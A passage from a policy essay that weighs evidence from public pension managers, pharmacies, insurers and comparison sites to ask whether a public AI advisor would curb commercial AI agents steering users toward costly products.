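Doubt about which agents are loyal can also keep people from paying for one. Suppose a loyal agent costs $240 a year and saves its user $400. If only half of the companies that claim to be loyal are, and the others save the user nothing, the expected saving is $200 and the subscription isn't worth buying. An honest company then loses a customer who would have come out $160 ahead.

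Published tests of AI agents and penalties for false claims of loyalty would together make the case for private competition much stronger. Users could then choose between agents based on evidence, without a government having to run one.

### Who can afford a loyal agent

According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a reported 35 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025, or about 4%, subscribed to Plus or Pro. Users who want to avoid ads without giving up messages need the $20 Plus plan rather than the $8 Go plan, according to prices in PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users*.

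For small savers, that protection can cost more than the harm it prevents. Fund B's extra fee on $5,000 is $40 a year, while the subscription costs $240. If the worker subscribed only for help with the pension, they would need at least $30,000 in savings for the first year's fee difference to cover the price. A subscription also helps with other purchases, but people with little money make fewer large purchases to spread the cost over.

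Skeptics can fairly reply that loyal advice doesn't always require a subscription. Claude's free version has no ads, and free ChatGPT users can turn theirs off if they accept fewer messages. A poorer worker with one question about pensions may need only a free version.

Such offers may not last. The Smith School researchers think today's companies can thrive side by side because of temporary conditions, including rapid growth and abundant capital. When money gets tighter, a company has to earn more from its free users or spend less on them. To protect those users, a government could pay private companies to serve them, as South Korea is doing, on condition that the companies take nothing from sellers. KT's plan for a marketplace shows why that condition would matter.

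## Do public competitors change what private firms charge?

The three positions disagree first over whether a public AI advisor would make commercial agents steer users less. Such advisors are too new to test this directly, but economists have studied public competitors in pensions, medicines and health insurance. These competitors usually help *switchers*, the people who move to the public service. The effect on prices for *stayers*, the people who remain with private firms, ranges from lower to higher.

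### Mexico's sales agents

In 1997 Mexico moved workers' retirement savings into accounts run by private companies. Seventeen companies offered nearly the same investment, mostly Mexican government bonds, and the law allowed none of them more than 20% of the market. A year later the companies were taking an average of 23 pesos out of every 100 that workers paid in, and many charged an annual fee as well, even though these conditions should have made them compete fiercely on fees.

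Hastings, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2013), in *Sales Force and Competition in Financial Product Markets*, attribute much of this to the companies' sales agents, who numbered more than 90,000. The agents they interviewed recalled promoting the size or international experience of the parent bank, and none reported explaining how to work out the price. Santander had the most agents and the second-largest market share, even though it charged an annual fee and two large rivals took the same percentage of salary without one.

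Companies charged a percentage of salary, a percentage of savings or both, so the cheapest company depended on a worker's wage, savings and employment. Hastings and colleagues used these differences to estimate how much cost affected workers' choices, and found that it mattered less in areas with more agents. The average price elasticity was 0.75, so a company that raised its fee by 10% would lose about 7.5% of its customers but still increase its income. Without the agents' influence, the elasticity would have been 1.93, and the same increase would have lost the company about 19% of its customers and reduced its income.

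Workers free of that influence would have paid 17% less at existing fees, because they would have chosen cheaper companies. If the companies had then adjusted their fees to these more careful customers, workers would have paid 62% less.

The researchers then simulated a government competitor. One of the seventeen companies, XXI, shared its brand with the social security administration. In the simulation, XXI stops charging on contributions and takes only 0.1% of savings a year. The table shows the simulated percentage change in total fees. The strict caps limit every company to 2% of salary and 2% of savings, and the loose caps to 3.2% and 5%.

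| Simulated policy | All workers | Low-income workers | High-income workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government competitor, strict fee caps | −1.8 | +11.8 | −6.3 |
| Government competitor, loose fee caps | +7.6 | +20.0 | +2.2 |
| Greater sensitivity to fees | −33.9 | −26.4 | −36.7 |
| Greater sensitivity and a government competitor | −38.5 | −22.1 | −44.5 |

With loose fee caps, XXI's market share would rise only from 2.8% to 6.4%, even though it would be by far the cheapest company. Several rivals would do better by raising their fees to the legal maximum and keeping the customers who mostly ignored fees, many of whom had low incomes.

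The last two rows show what happens if the least fee-sensitive quarter of workers becomes more sensitive to fees. The researchers based the size of this change on studies of clearer fee information in Mexico. Rivals would then have too few captive customers to gain from raising their fees, but low-income workers would still save slightly less with the government competitor than without it.

These simulations either keep each company's sales force as it was or remove its influence altogether. A real government fund might have hired agents of its own, and its rivals might have hired more in response.

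### Uruguay's state pension manager

Since Uruguay's private pension accounts began in 1996, a state-owned manager has competed with private ones. It now has three private competitors and nearly 40% of all members. After a change of government in 2005, the state-owned manager began cutting its fee, which had roughly halved by 2014. The private managers reduced theirs only slightly and became more profitable.

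They could do this because of *inertia*, the tendency to stay with a provider even when a better one is available. Only about 0.3% of members changed managers each year, although 95% of those who did chose the public one. About another 5.5% were new members. Managers had to charge everyone the same fee, so a fee low enough to win new members would have reduced their income from the much larger group of existing members, who were unlikely to leave.

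Blanchard, Fleitas and González Valdenegro (2026) modeled this market in *Regulation by Public Options* to estimate what would happen if the state sold its pension manager. The table shows fees as a percentage of gross wages and an average worker's savings (in thousands of dollars) after forty years. In the scenarios with a sale, the "public" columns describe the former public manager. The first and last rows use the fees that managers actually charged.

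| Scenario | Private fee | Public fee | Savings, private | Savings, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market in 2014–17 | 1.94 | 0.80 | 40.8 | 44.6 |
| State sells the public manager | 2.10 | 2.20 | 40.1 | 39.4 |
| State sells, and members are four times as sensitive to fees | 1.49 | 1.48 | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| Public manager charges nothing | 2.03 | 0 | 40.3 | 47.6 |
| Market under a fee cap, 2020 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 44.3 | 45.1 |

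Selling the public manager would more than double its fee and raise private fees by 8%. The public manager therefore helps private firms' members, but its own members get most of the benefit. Its members' savings would fall by more than 10% without it, compared with less than 2% for private firms' members.

If the public manager were sold, getting members to pay more attention to fees could bring the average fee back to about its earlier level, but former members of the public manager would still pay nearly twice their old fee. In the third row, a fee above the market average is four times as effective at prompting members to reconsider their choice, and fees fall to about 1.5%. The average member paid roughly that before the sale (0.6 × 1.94% + 0.4 × 0.80% = 1.48%). Attentive customers can force a profit-seeking manager to stay close to its rivals' fees, but they don't give any of the four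 managers a reason to charge as little as 0.80%. Blanchard and colleagues also think such a large change in behavior is unlikely, because earlier attempts in Uruguay hadn't reduced fees much.

Even a public manager that charged nothing wouldn't help workers who stayed with private managers. More of the fee-conscious workers would join it, and the private managers would raise their fees for the less attentive ones who remained.

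The fee cap helped stayers much more because it protected people who never compared managers. It limits every manager to 1.5 times the lowest fee in the market, and private fees fell by half when it took full effect in 2020. The cap worked this well only because the public manager charged so little. By keeping the cap low, the public manager helped stayers more than it had by competing. If four private managers had been charging the 2.1% or more shown in the second row, the same formula would have allowed fees above 3%.

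### Chile's public pharmacies

Between 2015 and 2018, 146 of Chile's 344 counties opened public pharmacies. The first mayor to open one was responding to public demands after a scandal over collusion among the three largest pharmacy chains. On average, public pharmacies charged 34% of what private ones did. They added little or no markup, and most bought through a state agency that could negotiate lower prices with manufacturers.

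The public pharmacies were also less convenient. Each county had only one, with shorter hours and longer waits, and the average resident had 20 private pharmacies closer to home. They stocked about two products per active ingredient, compared with 15 in the private sector.

Atal, Cuesta and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of the Public Option*, tracked private pharmacies' sales and prices before and after public pharmacies opened in their area. The timing of openings seems to have depended partly on unexpected delays in sanitary permits, and private prices showed no unusual trend beforehand, so the comparison is fairly convincing. Eighteen months after a public pharmacy opened, private pharmacies in the area were selling about 4% less and charging about 1% more.

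The likely explanation is *market segmentation*, in which different firms end up serving different kinds of customers. Suppose a private pharmacy buys a drug for $4. Fifty of its customers will pay up to $10 for it, and another fifty up to $12. At $10 the pharmacy sells to all 100 and makes 100 × $6 = $600. At $12 it sells to half of them and makes 50 × $8 = $400, so it charges $10.

Then a public pharmacy opens across town and sells the drug for $5. Forty of the customers with the $10 limit decide the saving is worth the trip. If the private pharmacy matched the new price, it would make only 100 × $1 = $100, even if all forty came back. If it keeps charging $10, it makes 60 × $6 = $360. It can make 50 × $8 = $400 by charging $12 to the fifty customers who will still pay, so it raises the price. If the forty who left had been an even mix of both kinds of customer, it would have made more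 by staying at $10.

In Chile, people who switched to public pharmacies saved about $144 a year, while those who stayed with private ones paid about $2 more. Among people with chronic illnesses, switchers saved $551 and stayers paid $8 more. Consumers as a whole saved 8.6% more than the public pharmacies cost to run, though this doesn't count the inconvenience to switchers. An evaluation that ignored the increase in private prices would have overstated the savings by more than 60%.

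The large majority of customers stayed with private pharmacies, but few people would notice a loss of $2 a year. In an experiment in Santiago, researchers gave some customers leaving private pharmacies a flyer about the local public one. If anything, these customers were more likely than others to vote for the mayor who had opened it.

Atal and colleagues note that most earlier work found that private prices fell when public competition increased. One example is a study of government milk stores in Mexico.

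### California's public insurers

California's health insurance exchange is a regulated marketplace where people choose between insurers' plans. About a third of its customers live in areas where a public insurer competes with private ones. Saltzman (2023), in *What Does a Public Option Do?*, used records of customers' choices from 2014 to 2019 to estimate what customers valued and what the public insurers were trying to achieve. The model fit best with public insurers giving a weight of 63% to consumers' benefit and 37% to profits in the market. Saltzman then simulated adding such an insurer to five markets that didn't have one.

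The study measures the effect on society as

change in welfare = change in consumers' benefit + change in private profits − 1.3 × change in net government spending

Government spending includes subsidies and any losses the public insurer makes. The factor of 1.3 allows for the economic harm that taxes do.

Adding a public insurer raised welfare where competition was weak. In the area around Monterey, where private insurers' profits were nearly double those in the other four markets, average premiums fell by 21.2%. Lower premiums meant lower subsidies, so net government spending fell by $779 per person a year. Welfare rose by $266 to $462 per person. In San Diego, where insurers already competed hard, premiums fell by only 2.7%. That was too little to make up for the public insurer's losses and the lower private profits, so welfare fell by $173 to $261 per person.

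The average premiums include the public plans, so they don't show how much people who stayed with private plans gained. A stricter calculation counts only the benefits people get through private plans. By that measure, the gain is $76 per person a year around Monterey but only $7 in Orange County, another competitive market.

The public insurer's goals mattered too. Across the five markets, average premiums fell by 6.4% with a public insurer, but by no more than 2.7% with a new private competitor that maximized profit. After subsidies, customers would have paid less with the private newcomer, but taxpayers would have paid more. The difference in premiums is evidence that adding a public company does more good than adding another private one.

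### Why the results differ, and what they mean for AI advice

More competitors do not always mean lower prices. Mexico's seventeen pension companies charged high fees, while San Diego had fewer insurers but left little for a public insurer to improve. One difference is that customers could compare offers more easily in San Diego. California's exchange requires plans at the same level of coverage to have the same deductibles and copayments, and its customers respond strongly to premiums. To compare pension companies, Mexican workers had to combine two kinds of fees with a forecast of their own earnings.

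You therefore can't tell much from the number of AI assistants about whether a public advisor would help. If users can already see which agents steer them, a public advisor would add as little as the public insurer did in San Diego. If they can't, it could help more, but users will also find it harder to recognize that it is better. Much of the gain around Monterey also came from lower subsidies, which have no counterpart in AI advice.

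Quality affects who switches. Uruguay's public manager was well regarded and became the market leader, especially among better-paid workers, whereas Chile's public pharmacies attracted people willing to accept inconvenience to save money. A clumsy public AI advisor would probably attract mainly people who worry a lot about conflicts of interest. Better quality would bring in more users, but it might not help those who stay with commercial agents. In Chile, private pharmacies lost more sales where the public one had a relatively wide range of products. The evidence on prices is unclear, because Atal and colleagues report larger price increases in their text where the public range was narrow, but their table shows the opposite.

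Inertia may be weaker for AI advice than for pensions, since people can switch agents within a minute. But a worker who follows a bad recommendation into Fund B could remain there long after changing agents, so a public advisor would do the most good if it reached people before they chose.

The biggest difference between these markets and the market for AI agents is how easily a firm can single out certain customers. Pension managers in Mexico and Uruguay had to charge everyone by the same fee schedule, and California restricts price discrimination by insurers. The operator of an AI agent isn't bound by a common price list, so it may be able to steer only the users who don't compare advice.

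An agent that can't tell its users apart might respond to a public advisor as Chile's private pharmacies did. Suppose it has 1,000 users worth $10 each to its operator. Steering would add $4 per user but drive away the 300 who would notice. Honest advice earns $10,000 and steering earns 700 × $14 = $9,800, so the operator stays honest. If a public advisor opens and attracts 150 of the 300 users who would notice, honest advice earns only $8,500 while steering still earns $9,800, so the operator now has a reason to steer the users who stayed.

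If the commercial agent can identify watchful users, it was already steering everyone else. Losing the watchful users to a public advisor would then neither help nor harm the users who stay.

Either outcome would be hard to detect. Researchers could find the 1% increase in pharmacy prices in Chile because sales data include prices. But an agent's advice can get worse without any price changing. For example, Fund B might still charge 1% a year while the agent sends more workers to it. To detect that, someone would have to ask commercial agents the same questions before and after the public advisor opened.

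Uruguay's cap would also be harder to copy, because a recommendation isn't a single number that a law can limit. A government could cap commissions instead. For products as similar as Funds A and B, it could also require agents to show the public advisor's pick whenever that pick was cheaper by a set margin. In 2005, Mexico similarly required pension sales agents to show customers a standard fee table and have them sign to confirm that they understood it. According to Hastings and colleagues, this increased price sensitivity about as much as removing the agents' influence would have.

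The Mexican results are in one respect more encouraging for a public AI advisor than they first appear. XXI was another pension company that inattentive workers could overlook. A public advisor would instead tell workers what each fund costs, which is closer to the simulated policy that cut fees by a third. If enough workers used it, Fund B might have to lower its fee for everyone, including those whose commercial agents had steered them there. But the simulated policy worked by reaching the quarter of workers who were least sensitive to fees, and they may be the least likely to seek out a public advisor.

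## Do people choose a public service, or only end up in it?

A public advisor could be better than every commercial agent and still have few users. In *The Irony of Health Care's Public Option*, Hoffman collects studies of people who failed to choose the better health plan. Over a third of the University of Michigan's employees picked a plan that was identical to another except that it covered fewer doctors and hospitals. Participants from the Wharton business school chose wrongly more than a quarter of the time in a simulated purchase. People could overlook a public plan just as easily. Hoffman argues that a public plan without a significant market share would put no pressure on private insurers. Direct File, the American government's free tax-filing service, also reached only a small share of eligible taxpayers.

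A government can avoid relying on people to choose the public service by making it the default. In Sweden and Britain, public pension defaults have given millions of people cheap, competent management of their savings without their having to compare options. It is much less clear that these defaults made private firms improve.

### Sweden's state pension fund

Swedish employers pay 18.5% of each worker's wages, up to a ceiling, into the state pension. Most of this goes to an income pension that grows with the country's wages, but 2.5 percentage points go to the *premium pension*, an individual account that the worker can invest in funds from an official list. Workers who pick no fund get the default, AP7 Såfa, a portfolio that the state agency AP7 manages. It holds only shares until the saver is 55, then moves 3–4% of the savings into bonds each year until age 75. AP7's *Års- och hållbarhetsredovisning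 2025* (2026) reports 5.8 million savers in Såfa.

When the system opened in 2000, the government urged people to choose their own funds, fund companies advertised heavily, and about two thirds of savers made a choice. Only 3% of the people who joined in 2005 chose funds on entry, according to *Statistik och fakta premiepensionen 2019*, from the fund companies' association, Fondbolagens förening. By 2018, 25% of the 2005 entrants had their own portfolio. Roughly 2% of the remaining default savers therefore left each year, which is slow, though faster than the 0.3% of Uruguayans who changed pension managers.

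*When Nudges Are Forever* (Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu, 2018) followed all 7.3 million savers from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the effects of the system's original design lasted "nearly two decades, if not forever". Most people who started in the default stayed there, and most who responded to the 2000 campaign kept holding funds of their own. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More*, the researchers warn against assuming that other defaults will last as long. Savers had almost 900 funds to choose from at the time, which may have put many of them off choosing.

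The size of the default is therefore poor evidence that Swedes prefer it. AP7 also offers its two building-block funds and three ready-made portfolios to people who want to pick their own level of risk. These have about 240,000 savers between them, or 4% of the number in the default, and some people may appear in that total twice. (Some savers in AP7 Såfa did choose it deliberately, so the 4% understates AP7's popularity.)

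AP7's share of premium pension assets has also grown without much persuasion. It had reached 42% by the end of 2018, and the government attributed the growth partly to new savers joining and fewer leaving, according to the trade magazine IPE. AP7 also received money when private funds closed. By the end of 2025, its share was about 52%.

### How the default's savers have done

The default is very cheap. Pensionsmyndigheten's *Årsredovisning 2025*, the annual report of the Swedish Pensions Agency, puts the average fee at 0.18% a year without AP7 and 0.11% with it. Since AP7 manages about 52% of the money, its own fee f must satisfy

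0.52 × f + 0.48 × 0.18 = 0.11

which gives roughly 0.05%. On savings of $50,000, that is about $25 a year, compared with $90 for the average private fund on the list, $100 for Fund A and $500 for Fund B.

Its returns have usually been better too. Only 13% of savers who chose their own funds beat the default over the long term, and more frequent switchers did worse on average, according to European Pensions' *Just 13% of self-select savers in Sweden's premium pension system outperform AP7*. But about half of those who chose their own funds beat the default in 2025. The table gives four comparisons, with long-run returns from the investors' group Better Finance, 2020 returns from IPE, and the share of savers who met the system's target from Pensionsmyndigheten's *Når premiepensionssystemet riksdagens mål* (2025).

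| Measure | State default | Other funds |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly return after inflation, 22 years from 2001 | 6.8% | 3.9% |
| Return in 2020 | 4.4% | 8.2% |
| Savers whose returns met the system's target | 99.1% | 90.6% |
| Average yearly fee, 2025 | about 0.05% | 0.18% |

Fees explain only a small part of the 2.9 percentage point gap in the first row. The gap in fees is now 0.13 points, though private funds used to charge more. Risk explains some of the rest. Younger savers in the default own only shares, and AP7 normally uses contracts that work like borrowing, so that each krona in its equity fund gains or loses 1.25 times as much as the market. The added risk raised returns over a period when shares did well, but it also made losses larger. AP7 as a whole lost 10.5% in 2011 and 9.5% in 2022.

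Millions of people have thus made a fairly bold investment decision without knowing it. The decision is defensible for a 30-year-old whose income pension is much safer, and it has made most of these people richer. But a default gives its designer a lot of power over people who aren't paying attention. When Pensionsmyndigheten surveyed pensioners about risk, it found that interest and knowledge were generally low, and concluded that more of the decisions should be left to experts and the design of the system.

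### Whether private funds improved

There is a good theoretical reason to expect a public default to discipline private firms better than an ordinary public competitor does. Chile's public pharmacies attracted price-conscious customers and left private pharmacies with those who cared less about price. A default instead takes the inattentive customers first, which leaves private firms with the more price-conscious ones.

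In the earlier model of an AI agent, each user was worth $10 a year to the operator, and steering could add $5. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users compare recommendations and leave if the agent steers them. Steering everyone brings in 700 × $15 = $10,500, more than the $10,000 from honest advice. Now suppose a public default takes 500 of the 700 users who never compare. The operator has 500 users left, and 300 of them compare. Steering now brings in only 200 × $15 = $3,000, while honest advice brings in $5,000, so the operator stops steering. As before, this result holds only if the operator can't tell which users compare.

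Sweden doesn't fit the theory very well, because many people left the default after salespeople persuaded them by phone, not because they had shopped carefully. Two of the companies that gathered savers this way, Falcon Funds and Allra, became the system's worst scandals, and courts later convicted people behind both. The same inertia that had protected people in the default kept most of Allra's savers in a bad fund, even after newspapers reported suspicions about the company in early 2017.

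The government responded by controlling the list of funds. It made private funds reapply under stricter rules in 2018, and since 2023 a public board has been replacing the open list with funds it selects by competitive tender. By the end of 2025 the list was down to 395 funds, and the board had selected 39 of them by tender. Pensionsmyndigheten reports that complaints about companies selling fund-management services were at their lowest since it began counting. The remaining complaints mostly concern long-established companies that are hard to reach and keep charging customers who want to cancel.

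Private funds on the list are now cheap, probably more because of the state's bargaining than because of competition from AP7. Fund companies have to give savers a discount that grows with the amount they manage. Sweden's financial supervisor said in 2026 that procurement had also lowered fees in the premium pension and in workplace pensions under collective agreements, according to European Pensions' *Pension fees create 'financial black hole' for savers*. Equivalent funds could cost considerably more in individual workplace pensions, where nobody bargains for the whole group. Fees are also low in the collectively agreed pensions, where AP7 doesn't compete, so a large buyer can apparently get good prices without a public competitor.

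### Britain's NEST

In Britain, employers usually choose the pension scheme for their workers. Since 2012 the law has required employers, starting with the largest firms, to enroll eligible workers in a pension, and workers stay in unless they opt out. Private providers had little interest in small firms with low-paid staff, so the government set up the National Employment Savings Trust (NEST), which must by law accept any employer that wants to use it to enroll its workers. A public loan covered NEST's start-up costs, to be repaid from members' charges.

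When NEST opened, it charged 1.8% of each contribution and 0.3% a year of the savings. In April 2015 the government capped charges in default funds at 0.75% a year. A provider at the cap charges 0.45 percentage points a year more than NEST, so NEST becomes cheaper for any contribution that stays invested for more than about 1.8 / 0.45 = 4 years, and much cheaper for a young worker, whose contributions can stay invested for decades.

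It is harder to show that NEST made other providers cheaper. Competition with NEST could explain why its main rivals for small employers, such as The People's Pension, also opened with low charges. But automatic enrollment was about to bring every provider millions of new customers, and charges on new workplace schemes had been falling for years before NEST existed. After 2015, the cap forced the most expensive schemes to cut their charges whether or not NEST threatened them. Evidence for NEST's effect would have to come from charges set before providers expected a cap, or from schemes already charging well below 0.75%. Even then, NEST opened across all of Britain at once, so there is no region without it to compare.

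NEST's duty to accept everyone also complicates any comparison of average charges. Suppose private providers charge large employers 0.4% and small ones 0.8%, and hold equal amounts of money from each. Their average charge is 0.6%. If the small employers all move to NEST, the private average falls to 0.4% even though no private provider has cut its charges. The move is good for workers at the small firms, but the fall in the private average isn't evidence of competition.

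### Would people choose a public AI assistant?

Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered an experiment that could give a first answer. They planned to show each of about 5,000 American adults ten sets of hypothetical assistants. Half would see only versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, while the other half would also see a public assistant from the U.S. Digital Service, which some descriptions call "Powered by Google and OpenAI". The assistants would differ in price, usage limits and a performance score from 60 to 90, and participants could pick none of them in any set. The public assistant would cost at most $15 a month and the private ones at most $30.

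Comparing the two groups should show where a public assistant's users come from. For example, people might choose a private assistant 80% of the time in the first group, and in the second choose a private one 65% of the time and the public one 20%. Then 15 of those 20 points would have come from private companies and 5 from people who would otherwise have chosen nothing. However, the second group sees three assistants at a time and the first group only two. A third private assistant would also have taken some choices from the other two, so the 15 points would overstate the effect of public ownership. Lee and Yang plan to fit a model of demand, which could correct for some of this.

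They expected to finish collecting data in April 2026 but apparently hadn't published results by early December. The results will probably be more informative about public assistants in general than about loyal advice, since none of the features they vary concerns ads or commissions. Participants also can't overlook the public assistant, though Hoffman's examples suggest that real customers easily could.

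Existing survey evidence covers only private companies' assistants. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. (Zou works at Profound, a company that helps brands track how AI assistants mention them.) ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Gemini for 25%. But 43% deliberately used different assistants for different kinds of tasks, so people who don't intend to give up ChatGPT might still use a public advisor that specialized in pensions and insurance.

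Trust could be a bigger obstacle at first. Among people who knew of each assistant but didn't use it, 54% ranked ChatGPT among their three most trusted, 60% ranked Gemini there, and only 41% ranked Claude there. Among people who used Claude, the figure was 76%. Zou describes this as trust that companies earn through use, but acknowledges that the survey can't rule out that people use the assistants they already trust. If use does build trust, a public advisor would benefit from anything that got people to try it once. People might trust it more or less than Claude at first, depending on what they think of their government.

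Users said they would pay about $6.46 a month for answers without sponsored content, or $78 a year, well below the $240 cost of an ad-free ChatGPT subscription. That amount stayed flat as tasks became more sensitive, while the amount they would pay to keep human reviewers out of their conversations rose by more than half. People seem to regard sponsored answers as a constant annoyance, not as something more harmful when the stakes are higher. This evidence suggests that many would undervalue pension advice given in their interest.

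Most people also aren't strongly attached to the assistants they have. In March 2026 the median American adult would have accepted $11.40 to give up AI chatbots for a month, according to *What is Generative AI Worth?*, although a minority who valued them much more raised the average to $124.50. Convenience could therefore easily decide which assistant the typical person uses, so it matters who sets the default.

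### What a default would mean for an AI advisor

Where a government can supply a decent default product, as with pensions, the product will usually protect inattentive people better than a default advisor would. The default fund AP7 Såfa works for savers who never ask a question, whereas a worker with a public advisor already installed would still have to open it, ask about the pension and follow the answer. Advice is still useful for purchases that can't have a default, such as flights and sofas, and for people wondering whether to leave a default pension.

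Pension authorities and employers could offer the advisor when people have to decide. Sweden's Pensionsmyndigheten took a step in this direction in 2025, when it launched a new version of its fund list with built-in support for people choosing their own funds and added a tool that shows how fees affect savings over time. For people who have left the default, it has also prepared a yearly reminder to review their choice. These services reach savers at little extra cost because savers already have an account with the agency.

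For everyday shopping, phone makers and the owners of popular apps control the default advisor and can charge a lot for that position. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. A public advisor couldn't outbid that, so a government would have to require phone makers to install one, or at least to offer users a choice during setup.

South Korea is getting its subsidized agents into popular apps by choosing operators that already own such apps. 안 and 정 (2026) report in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작* that Kakao will offer its agent through its messenger, which most Koreans use, while KT will add its own to the Daum search portal and its television service. SK Telecom's will also work by phone call and text message, which should help older people. These are good ways to reach people who would never look for a new assistant. But KT also plans to put its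 agent into the services of partners such as the fashion retailer Musinsa, and Kakao's partners include Shinhan Bank. If either company's agent favored the company's partners, people would still keep using it out of habit.

Commercial agents could also move people out of public defaults that already work. Swedish savers stay in AP7 Såfa partly because leaving takes some effort, and phone salespeople could reach only a limited number of them. An agent with access to a worker's pension account could suggest Fund B in the middle of another conversation and make the switch in seconds, and it could do this for all its users. Sweden had an early version of this problem when companies used software to switch funds for thousands of customers at once, and its pension authority blocked such mass switches in 2011. A similar rule for AI agents could require savers to confirm any move out of the default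 themselves, on a page that shows the difference in fees.

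## Do government comparison sites make sellers compete?

Government comparison websites are the closest existing thing to a public AI advisor. They take no money from sellers and estimate what each electricity contract or insurance plan would cost a particular person. People who use them can save money, but many people never use them. Sellers can also see each other's published prices, which has weakened competition in some markets.

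### How commission shapes a comparison

Commercial comparison sites are usually free to use because sellers pay them a commission on each sale. A site may therefore leave out sellers that don't pay or list the highest payers first. It may also show only the offers that its paying sellers choose to supply.

Nearly all commercial energy comparison sites in Australia worked on commission in 2018, according to The New Daily's *This is the energy comparison site you should be using* (2018). One of them, iSelect, told visitors it would compare all the plans its partner retailers offered in their area and recommend the most suitable or competitive one. It later admitted this was misleading. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v iSelect Limited* (2020) explains that the retailers had no contractual duty to give iSelect their best rates. They sold some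 cheaper plans outside iSelect and others only through iSelect's call center. About 38% of people who compared plans may have been eligible for a cheaper one from a partner retailer outside iSelect. The site disclosed some of these limits, but on separate pages linked from the bottom of the screen.

The problem with iSelect was its incomplete list of plans; the court didn't find that it ranked plans by commission. An AI agent with the same list could pick the cheapest plan on it every time and pass any test that covered only those plans.

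iSelect had to pay A$8.5 million, of which A$7.3 million was for the misleading claim. Its gross profit on online customers who may have been eligible for a cheaper plan was about A$3.9 million. If all of that profit had depended on the claim, making it would have paid off unless the chance of such a penalty was above 3.9/7.3, or about 53%. The court considered the true benefit to iSelect impossible to calculate.

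According to The Conversation, Britain's competition authority thought commercial comparison sites could bargain for lower tariffs if they were free to leave sellers out. It also worried that consumers were annoyed to find tariffs they couldn't switch to through the site. The same article argues instead for a single nonprofit site that lists every tariff and handles every switch. *A "Parasite Market"* (Antal, 2020) argues for shutting down the commercial sites, on the grounds that one noncommercial site could provide a better service for much less money.

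### Australia's public energy sites

Australian prices give the bargaining argument little support. *Empowered to switch* (2025), by the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government, cites a 2020 University of Melbourne study which found that the best offer on the government's site, Energy Made Easy, was on average 4% cheaper than the best offers on private sites.

The Australian Energy Regulator runs Energy Made Easy with public money. The site covers every retailer and every plan on sale in the areas it serves, according to the Queensland Competition Authority (2025). Users can enter their electricity meter number, which lets the site retrieve their consumption over the past year. It then sorts the plans by estimated total cost, including discounts. Users who don't share data get an estimate based on similar households nearby.

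The regulator redesigned the site in October 2023. It made the meter number the default way to share data, simplified the results, and showed users how their current retailer's best offer compared with the cheapest plan. The table shows what users did before and after the redesign.

| What users did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the results after starting a search | 70% | 84% |
| Entered their meter number | 39% | 64% |
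| Opened a plan's details after seeing the results | 9% | 26% |
| Moved to another retailer (among those who entered a meter number) | 22% | 25% |

(The report's own summary gives slightly higher figures for the last three rows after the redesign.)

The increase in switching is hard to credit to the redesign alone. Many more people entered their meter number after the redesign, so the last row compares two different groups. Retailers also had until the end of September 2023 to start mentioning the site on the first page of their bills, which brought in new visitors. In the regulator's pop-up surveys, the share of users who came after seeing the site on a bill rose from 7% to 23%, according to the Behavioural Economics Team's *Better bills impact report* (2025). More than 60% of these users had never switched retailers. Public services usually struggle to reach such people. A government could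 similarly require pension statements and insurance renewals to mention a public AI advisor.

The state of Victoria has its own site, Victorian Energy Compare. The Victorian Government reports that people who used it in 2025 could save A$170 on average by switching to a better offer. That figure doesn't show how many of them switched, or how many would have found the same plan without the site. *Delivering Cheaper Energy Bills For Victorians*, an undated ministerial statement by Lily D'Ambrosio, reports that more than 2.7 million people had used the site and puts the average saving at A$330 in the first year.

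Victoria has paid people to use its energy comparison site. But consumers had "not been overly drawn" to taxpayer-funded comparison sites, according to ESD News' *New regulations expose energy price gouging through ‘free’ comparison sites*. Telling people what they could gain from the Victorian site did encourage them to visit it, according to a randomized experiment in Uddin, Wang and Smyth's *Do government-initiated energy comparison sites encourage consumer search and lower prices?* (2021).

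### A letter about drug insurance

The best evidence on how much a little effort deters people comes from Medicare, which subsidizes private drug insurance for older Americans. Its website, Plan Finder, uses a list of someone's medicines to estimate what every available plan would cost them over a year. In 2006 people could also phone Medicare, and staff would enter the caller's medicines, identify a cheap plan and offer to enroll the caller. Yet in a national survey only 18% of people had reviewed a comparison based on their own medicines.

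In *Comparison Friction*, Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of mailing people the comparison. They recruited patients of the University of Wisconsin's hospitals who were 65 or older, and entered each person's medicines into Plan Finder. A randomly chosen group received a letter showing the cost of their current plan, the name and cost of the cheapest plan, how much they would save by switching, and the deadline. A printout listed the costs of all the other plans. The control group received a letter that only referred them to the Plan Finder website. Both groups also received a booklet on how to use the site.

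Among the 406 people who completed the follow-up survey, 28% of those who received the personal letter switched plans, compared with 17% of the others. The letter reduced predicted costs by an average of about $100 a year, or 5%, across all recipients, including those who didn't switch.

The letter seems to have done more than increase the number of switchers. After adjusting for differences between the groups, it caused about 10 more people in 100 to switch and saved $103 per recipient. If the extra switchers accounted for all the savings, each would have saved

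$103 / 0.098 ≈ $1,050

which is about twice what the average participant could have saved by moving to the cheapest plan. The extra switchers may have had unusually expensive plans. The letter probably also helped people who would have switched anyway to choose better, since 9% of its recipients moved to the very cheapest plan, compared with 2% of the other group.

About half the people invited refused to take part, and the participants were better educated and less satisfied with their plans than older Americans in general. But the letter saved people without a college degree $129 on average, more than it saved graduates, so the result doesn't seem to depend on education.

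Participants left most of the possible savings unclaimed. The cheapest plan would have cut their costs by 30% on average, but 72% of those who got the personal letter kept their existing plan. Some may have had good reasons, such as trusting their insurer. But Kling and colleagues later showed people in the comparison group their own plan beside the one that had been cheapest for them, without naming either. Of those who hadn't chosen the cheapest plan, 63% didn't pick their own.

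The experiment can't show whether insurers cut their prices when customers can compare them easily, because a few hundred letters in Wisconsin gave insurers no reason to. To see how sellers respond, researchers have studied laws that made prices public across a whole market.

### When every price becomes public

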